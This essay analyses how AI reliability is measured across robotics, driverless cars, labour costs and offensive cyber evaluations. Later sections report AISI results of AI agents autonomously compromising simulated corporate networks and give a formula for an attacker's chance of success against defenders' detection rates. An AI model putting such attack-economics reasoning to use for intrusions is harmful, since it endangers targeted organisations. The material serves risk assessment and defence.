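The study compared two kinds of robot model. One was trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then fine-tuned on a single task, while the other was trained on that task alone. The broadly trained models did better overall. The tests included five long tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple. Using success rates, the team could distinguish the two kinds of model on only two of these tasks. Using partial credit, it could distinguish them on four, because a score with several levels gives more information per trial than a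 pass or fail.

The TRI team warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. The team's own confidence intervals also leave out a source of chance, since training the same model twice can produce two models of different quality.

### Prepared stations and unfamiliar places

A robot may do well at a station prepared for it and badly everywhere else. Nguyen and colleagues tested both situations in *RoboColosseum* between September and October 2026. In one part, developers' models learned each task from 100 demonstrations recorded at the test site with the same robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 then completed 84% of trials with a single research-grade arm and 94% with a two-armed robot.

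In the other part, evaluators in homes, offices, factories and food courts made up tasks with whatever objects were there. The models got no training on the specific tasks. Two models attempted each task one after the other with the same starting position and time limit, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. In 5,699 such comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing. The success rate fell from 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

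The gap between 94% and 13% isn't due only to preparation, since the tasks also differed and some evaluators chose very hard ones, but it is too large to ignore. A factory robot that repeats one job at one station is closer to the 94% case, and a household robot is closer to the 13% case.

*RoboArena* (2025) also used blind comparisons to rank general-purpose robot models, with more than 600 pairs of trials and seven models. Its evaluators could choose their own tasks, which makes it practical to test in many places. The top model in a ranking may still fail most of the time. In *RoboColosseum*, MolmoAct2 scored between 58% and 77% in comparisons with an average system, where a win meant making more progress and a tie counted as half. Its success rate on the same categories of task was between 6% and 13%.

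General-purpose models did surprisingly well in these comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 made about 12 points more progress than the specialised robot models it was compared with, and GPT-6 Astra made about 11 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. All of them still failed most tasks.

The robot maker Figure reports a much higher success rate. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites Figure's claim that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and Figure counted only complete tasks. Figure chose the tasks and reported the results itself, so the 56% isn't comparable with the 13%. The result does suggest rapid progress on those jobs, but a robot that fails 44% of the time still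 needs somebody at home to finish the work.

Factories can also change the job to suit the robot. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes robot arms that pack a product together with a bag of accessories. The engineers began at a mock work cell in a Siemens laboratory. Human packers typically shake the bag so its contents settle, then curl it to fit the package. Both movements were hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and shaking was also hard for a model with no memory of what it had just done. The engineers dropped both steps and instead had an arm push protruding accessories into the cavity and press the bag flat. This is good engineering, but a success rate on the revised job doesn't show that the robot can do the job as people do it.

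### Dropping an object and trying again

Recovering from a mistake within a trial is a real skill, because the robot has to detect its own failure and continue from whatever state it has left things in. A robot that drops a towel, notices and picks it up again has done what its owner wanted, only more slowly. In pass@k, by contrast, a tester resets everything between attempts and someone else selects the successful one.

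Suppose each grasp succeeds 70% of the time and the time limit allows three grasps. If a failed grasp does no harm, the robot picks up the object in 97% of trials. Now suppose that one failed grasp in five knocks the object off the table, out of reach. The robot then succeeds in 91% of trials with three grasps, and in only 92% with unlimited time. If the object is an egg that breaks on the first failed grasp, the success rate stays at 70% regardless of the time limit.

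Extra time therefore helps a robot with towels but not with eggs. A tester should count repeated grasps as part of one trial if the robot recovers alone and within the limit. If an employee puts the object back, the tester should record a failure or an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule to their prepared tasks. When an evaluator stops a robot that might damage something, they score the trial as a failure with zero progress, whatever the robot had achieved by then.

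Developers can train robots to recover from mistakes. Amin and colleagues had experts take over when the robot made a mistake, partly to teach it how to recover. They found that corrections alone weren't enough, because people intervene inconsistently and can't easily teach subtler qualities such as speed. The robot learned those qualities from its own attempts.

### Driving, where some failures are final

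A self-driving car can recover from many mistakes, for example by going round the block after a missed turn or braking when it has misjudged a gap. But it can't undo a collision by trying again, and the people it injures never agreed to take part in a trial. Safety researchers therefore compare the number of crashes per mile for self-driving cars with the number for human drivers.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying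 crash rates.

| Type of crash, whoever was at fault | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

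The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even minor scrapes during the years IIHS studied, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Many human drivers don't report even crashes of that kind, so the human crash rate is probably too low and the 68% may understate Waymo's advantage.

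Waymo makes different adjustments. It leaves motorways out of the human figures, allows for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes, adds an estimate of unreported ones. These choices affect the size of the difference, but IIHS used its own method and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%, which makes Waymo's figure much more credible. The check isn't fully independent, because IIHS relied on crash reports from the companies and on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

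Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles equals about one in every 300,000 five-mile rides, compared with one in 53,000 for human drivers. A robot arm with a success rate of 99.9%, which would be excellent for folding shirts, fails once in a thousand attempts. But crash rates don't include cases where a car stops in the road and waits for someone to move it, so they measure safety, not how often the service works without help.

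Measuring rare failures also takes many miles of driving. Even a car that never crashed would have to drive about 14 million miles before anyone could say, with 95% confidence, that its serious-injury crash rate was below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo has driven farther than that, with about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Results for a single city can be much less certain. IIHS put Waymo's crash rate in Austin at 4% above that of human drivers, based on a small number of miles. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there, and the company reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

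## Cost and the comparison with human workers

A useful way to compare AI systems with human workers is by the cost of one finished job that passes inspection, just as we can compare driverless cars with human drivers by crashes per mile.

Suppose a run costs c, checking its result costs v, and each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A buyer who keeps trying until a result passes needs 1/p runs on average. If the check is sound, the expected cost of an accepted result is therefore

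(c + v) / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes comparing language models by the expected cost of a correct solution, and comparing that cost with what a human expert would be paid to solve the same problem. The table shows the calculation for an invented job that a person would do for $60 and an agent can attempt for $2 a run.

| Way of getting the job done | Agent succeeds 30% of the time | Agent succeeds 90% of the time |
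|---|---|---|
| Retry until a free automatic check accepts | $6.67 | $2.22 |
| Retry until a $20 human check accepts | $73 | $24 |
| One run and a $20 human check, then a person if it fails | $64 | $28 |
| A person from the start | $60 | $60 |

Delegating saves money when p is greater than (c + v) divided by the person's price. This threshold is 37% with the human check and just over 3% with the free check. It is the same whether the buyer retries after a failure or gives the job to a person.

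Damage from failed runs raises the cost, especially when the success rate is low. If each failed run costs $100 to clean up, the cost with a human check rises from $24 to $36 at a 90% success rate, and from $73 to $307 at 30%. A check that accepts some wrong results makes correct results look cheaper than they are.

The formula also assumes that a second run is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent always solves 30% of a company's tasks and never solves the rest, retrying is useless, and a person should take over after one failure. Even with a free check, the average cost is then $2 plus 70% of $60, or $44 instead of $6.67. *Cost-of-Pass* avoids this mistake by calculating the cost separately for each problem. If no model can solve a problem, the models' cost is infinite and the human expert's price is the best available.

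### What review does to a 90-fold speedup

The same arithmetic applies to time. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models' work with that of experienced professionals, and estimates how much time a professional would save by asking a model for a draft, reviewing it, and redoing the task if the draft isn't good enough.

The average task took a professional 404 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in 4.5 minutes, and a professional took 109 minutes to review it. About 39% of drafts were satisfactory. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster if we count only the model's time. Asking for new drafts until one is satisfactory takes (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than doing the task by hand. Asking for one draft and redoing the task by hand if the draft fails is 1.12 times faster.

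*Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that the 1.12 speedup assumes every failed draft is worthless. If the professional could repair failed drafts instantly, the speedup would be 3.56, so the true figure for one try lies between the two. A model that never failed would also reach only 3.56, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reading each draft. A larger speedup would require people to review faster or review less.

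GDPval doesn't count the time someone spends reviewing the professional's own work, although it acknowledges that such review is common. If that review also takes 109 minutes, the speedup from repeated drafts rises from 1.39 to 1.76.

### People fail too

In the example, the person paid $60 never fails and nobody checks their work, which favors the person. In METR's study of code review, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. If a person's $60 job needs a $20 check and passes 68% of the time, the formula gives $118 per accepted result, and the agent that succeeds 30% of the time is cheaper at $73. This probably overstates the human cost, since people usually revise rejected work instead of starting again, but the comparison depends heavily on whether both are held to the same standard.

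Published human baselines often don't measure how a typical person performs. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would meet that standard. The claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks is therefore closer to pass@k for a group than to a typical person's score.

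Other tests compare AI only with successful human work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with work that a paid professional delivered, so the comparison leaves out freelancers who would have failed. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. At that rate, trying the agent first saves money only if the run and the inspection together cost less than 15.8% of the freelancer's fee.

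METR's human testers average about five years of relevant experience but are new to each project, whereas an employer normally compares an agent with staff who know the job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made that comparison in November 2026. Its *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work and that none met its standard for employees.

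### Measuring agents against human success rates

METR's time horizons require the same success rate, such as 50%, at every task length, but people also succeed less often on longer tasks. Applying METR's method to its human testers' attempts gives them a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But their success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, so they still do better on very long tasks.

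Some analysts therefore propose defining the horizon as the longest task on which an agent succeeds at least as often as people do. For GPT-5, that is about four and a half hours. The idea is sensible because nobody expects a human engineer to finish every month-long project, and a 50% success rate may be a higher standard than the person the agent would replace could meet.

A model's success curve and the human one can cross almost anywhere if their slopes are nearly the same. On METR's data, the crossing point is a little over seven hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and more than 800,000 years (444 billion minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. METR considers its human success rates weak because the testers had limited incentive to persist with hard tasks. On a 16-hour task, its fitted curve gives the testers a 22% chance of success. If properly motivated people would succeed half the time on such a task,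 the crossing point for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39 minutes. I would not use a measure this unstable to rank models until someone collects better human data.

### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

The time allowed can also change whether humans or AI agents score higher. In METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the human score is the best result from several people who each spent a working day on the problem.

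The agents in that comparison date from 2024, and they gained much less from extra time than people did. METR now includes RE-Bench tasks in the set it uses to measure time horizons, and the time horizons of leading agents have grown since 2024 from well under an hour to about a working week. The 2024 ranking is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the reversal is still a good reason to compare people and agents at more than one time limit.

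### MirrorCode and runs that last for days

Newer agents can make use of far more than 32 hours. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program any number of times. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen.

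Many coding benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10 of computing. The MirrorCode paper allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and Epoch AI now allows ten billion tokens and seven days for its leaderboard. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At $120 an hour, the engineer's work would cost roughly $10,000 to $82,000, so the agent cost between 0.3% and 2.6% as much. A test with a $10 limit would not have shown this ability.

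The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an obscure command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rules, a task is unsolved if any test fails. A buyer who needed a perfect copy would have had to keep paying, but most buyers would be willing to fix one command by hand.

MirrorCode suits agents unusually well because the original program supplies the right answers, so checking takes almost no effort. Someone who wants new software has no original to compare it with. The models may also have seen the open-source programs during training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results.

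### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of running agents was growing faster than the length of the tasks they could do. If so, METR's trend would increasingly reflect capabilities that were too expensive for anyone to use, which Ord compared to Formula 1 racing.

Ord took a METR chart of the horizon that each model reached at different spending limits, and divided the limit by the horizon to get an hourly price. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes. At two hours it cost $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly prices. Ord called this moderate evidence and warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model.

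Ord's method overstates the cost, because a spending limit is the most an agent may spend on a task, and most successful runs cost much less. GPT-5 needed a limit above $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but METR's token records imply that its typical successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. The high limit mattered mainly for much longer tasks, and successes on those tasks raised the fitted horizon, so Ord in effect divided the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one.

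In the same records, successful runs near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. That is too low as an overall figure, because agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks and buyers also pay for failed runs. Doubling it to allow for a 50% success rate gives only 6%. Review can add far more. If it takes 27% as long as doing the job by hand, as in GDPval, and is paid at the same hourly rate, the cost per accepted result rises to (3% + 27%) / 0.5, or 60% of the human price.

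### From $4,560 a puzzle to $12

As prices fall, a capability that was once too expensive for anything but a demonstration can become practical for ordinary use. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 is a well-documented case. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported two results for a preview of o3. With six samples per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. The extra computing solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100, for about $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

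A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle. The price of a slightly better result had fallen almost 400-fold, although it was still more than twice what a person cost. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* uses this comparison to illustrate the model's efficiency, but the size of the drop depends partly on the starting point. The preview used 1,024 samples per puzzle, an extravagant way to gain 12 points, and it had no public price, so ARC Prize's figure relies on the price of a later model.

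Prices usually fall more slowly than that. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of about five to ten each year. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a roughly fivefold drop per year. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it will cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

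These declines have occurred because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, newer models often reach an answer in fewer tokens, and better chips and software make each token cheaper. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of reliable everyday work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

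Cheaper runs also allow more attempts for the same money. After a tenfold price cut, the $2 agent can make ten runs for $2. If the runs are independent and a free, sound check is available, its chance of delivering a correct result rises from 30% to 97%. If each result needs the $20 human check instead, the same price cut only lowers the cost of an accepted result from $73 to $67.

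## Attackers who can try again

Cheap retries help attackers as well as legitimate users. An agent sent to break into a company's network needs to succeed only once. A failed attempt uses a little of the attacker's computing, while any damage falls on the victim. The attacker also doesn't need a reviewer to find the successful attempt, because a break-in either gives access or doesn't. Pass@k with a large token budget can therefore be the right measure of this kind of misuse, although it overstates the reliability of a customer service agent.

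An attacker can fail without consequence only as long as nobody reacts. A failed attempt may set off an alarm, prompt the company to fix the weakness or lead the police to the attacker.

### The chance of success before being caught

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders catch each failed attempt with probability d, which ends the attack. The attacker succeeds with probability p and gets caught with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise nothing has changed, and the attacker tries again until one or the other happens. The chance of succeeding before being caught is therefore

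p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | Defenders catch no failures | They catch 1% | They catch 10% | They catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The formula is simpler as odds. The attacker's odds of eventual success are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by d. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has odds of 1 to 19. If defenders catch a tenth of failures, the odds become 10 to 19, or 34%. If they catch every failure, the attacker gets only one try, and the chance of success is p, which is pass@1. If they catch none, the chance is 100%, which is pass@k for an unlimited k.

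The formula assumes unlimited attempts. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and no risk of capture, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and one who can make only 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding. A limit on attempts matters less when defenders catch the attacker after a tenth of failures, because the attack then lasts about seven attempts on average before the attacker succeeds or is caught. In that case, ten attempts give the attacker a 27% chance of success, compared with 34% for unlimited attempts.

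It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for repeated attacks on one target. If 5% of companies have a weakness that the agent can always exploit and the rest have none, repeating a failed attack on the same company is useless, but attacking another company might work. An attacker who tries 1,000 companies with a 0.5% chance at each can expect five successes and has a 99% chance of at least one. The chance of success, p, can also change after a failure, rising if the attacker learns from it and falling if the defender does.

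The attacker must also recognise success and be forced to stop when caught. An alarm doesn't count towards d if nobody acts on it, and neither does a blocked connection if the attacker can reconnect from somewhere else.

When p is small, halving it protects a company about as well as doubling d. If p is 5% and d is 10%, either change lowers the attacker's chance of success from 34% to about 20%. But if defenders never catch anyone, halving p only makes the attacker wait twice as long on average.

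### Short hacking exercises with large budgets

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published the most detailed evidence on how budgets affect hacking. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. McFadyen and colleagues used data from ten models on 71 of these exercises, with five runs per exercise and up to 50 million tokens per run. The scaffold gave the agent oracle feedback, meaning a signal when it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, because intruders can usually see whether they have got in. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

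AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains quickly become more expensive.

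AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the short runs are independent and nobody reacts to failures, an attacker needs an average of 20 short runs, or 40 million tokens, per success. Long runs could use up to 167 million tokens per success. But if defenders catch a tenth of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is 34% with short runs and 81% with long ones. A longer run may also give defenders more to notice, which would narrow the gap. A tester who wants to know the worst case therefore has to try large budgets, even when small ones appear to use fewer tokens per success.

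Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, including the cost of failed runs. On hard tasks, this cost first falls as the token limit rises, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Setting the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest shows what an attack would cost someone who spends sensibly.

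McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. But at $10 a run, many criminals could afford the high budget.

### Two hours or fourteen

The budget also changes the estimated time horizon. To compare models over time, AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon under this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated 80% horizon, for example, is 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert that long.

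AISI estimates that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower limit, they would double about every three months at the higher one. A government that plans around the trend at the lower limit could therefore underestimate how capable the models are and overestimate how much time it has left.

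The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, because the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for those. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six in every run with just 2.5 million tokens, so the suite is no longer hard enough to measure the limits of the strongest models. AISI keeps the low token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

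### A 32-step attack

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an agent must complete a chain of 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, and now estimates about 20 hours.

The first study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain, since 59 percentage points would be 19 extra steps and the best single run completed 22 in total. The person running the agent needed more money to get the improvement, but no special skill.

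Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But counting steps can overstate progress. The best run finished 69% of the steps, which would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task.

No model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded no completions. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. An attacker with a 30% chance per run and no risk of capture would have a 66% chance of succeeding within three runs. But three successes in only ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

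These results come from small, undefended simulated networks where failure had no consequences, and the agents started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. In the formula, d is therefore zero, and p is probably too high because real defences would block some steps. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for much the same reason.

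### Zero Energy, a hardened network

The latest results, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not plant a route through the network. The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without any hints.

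Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refer to an unusually fast run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used 73.1 million tokens or more, so it would have scored at most 50% under the narrow suite's limit of 50 million tokens.

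Retries hardly matter for an agent this dependable. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even at that rate, an attacker who keeps retrying until caught would succeed 88% of the time if defenders caught half of all failures. To make much difference, defenders would have to stop the agent during an attempt.

Speed then becomes important, although the scores don't show it. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An agent that needs 15.4 hours would finish before being shut out 45% of the time, and one that needs 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Two agents with perfect records on an undefended range could therefore perform very differently against active defenders.

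Zero Energy had nobody who could respond. It ran automated protection software, but no human or AI team investigated alerts. Zorz lists several other reasons for caution:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.
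- A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones, as AISI had intended them to.

The last of these is the most serious because it removed a stage of the attack. However, AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

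GPT-6 Astra was less successful against real products than on the one simulated network where it had a perfect record. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attacked real software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

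### Slow retries in a biology laboratory

An agent can attack many copies of a simulated network at once and learn within hours or days whether it has succeeded. In a biology laboratory, cells take days to grow however many tokens an attacker buys, materials cost money, and a beginner may not recognise a failed step. If an attempt takes a week and succeeds 5% of the time, eight weeks allow eight attempts and a 34% chance of at least one success.

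*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on AI help for beginners. It reports a randomized trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

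Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These are success rates after as many attempts as people could fit into eight weeks, so the chance of success per attempt was lower. Attempts were unlimited, but people did not necessarily have time for many. In the DNA assembly task, for example, participants waited up to 24 hours for laboratory results before they knew whether a sample was correct.

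Choosing among answers was also a problem. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the cell culture task, the only task with enough successes to test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

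So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The setting was easier than a real attempt because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Someone acting alone would have to buy both, and each purchase could attract attention. In the formula, a failed attempt would then cost more and carry a higher risk of capture. The participants also never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

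There are other reasons the trial could understate what AI can do for a beginner. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. The models are also more than a year old. Most of the trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It is good evidence that models' high scores on biology questions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about current models.

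### Attacks reported in autumn 2026

In early November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software companies were already finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities than before. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

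Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were using agent programs that security professionals had developed for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers.

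This is close to the attacker in the formula who makes many attempts with little effort. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the agents tried to exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems "in quick succession". Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could do further work.

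The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. So the attackers were succeeding through persistence and scale rather than by inventing new techniques, as the agents did on Zero Energy. Fixing known weaknesses is a sensible response because it lowers p for every attempt, including those by attackers who are never caught.

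The attackers' tools probably explain part of the difference from AISI's latest results. Open models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but not by much on short exercises. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. The gap may be larger for the newest abilities. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed that open model significantly below the leading ones, both at developing attacks and on "The Last Ones". (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

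The NCSC's assessment can't be used to estimate p or d. Victims report incidents, but nobody counts all the failed attempts, and the public account gives no totals. The assessment does support the view that a low success rate per attempt should not reassure defenders much when attempts take little effort and there are many targets.

Current programs are noisy and easy to detect, which helps defenders. The NCSC warns that this may change if future programs prioritize stealth. For an attacker who has a 5% chance per attempt and keeps trying until caught, cutting the share of failures that defenders catch from 10% to 1% would raise the chance of eventual success from 34% to 84%, with no improvement in the model's hacking ability.

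## Threats that depend on real-world reliability

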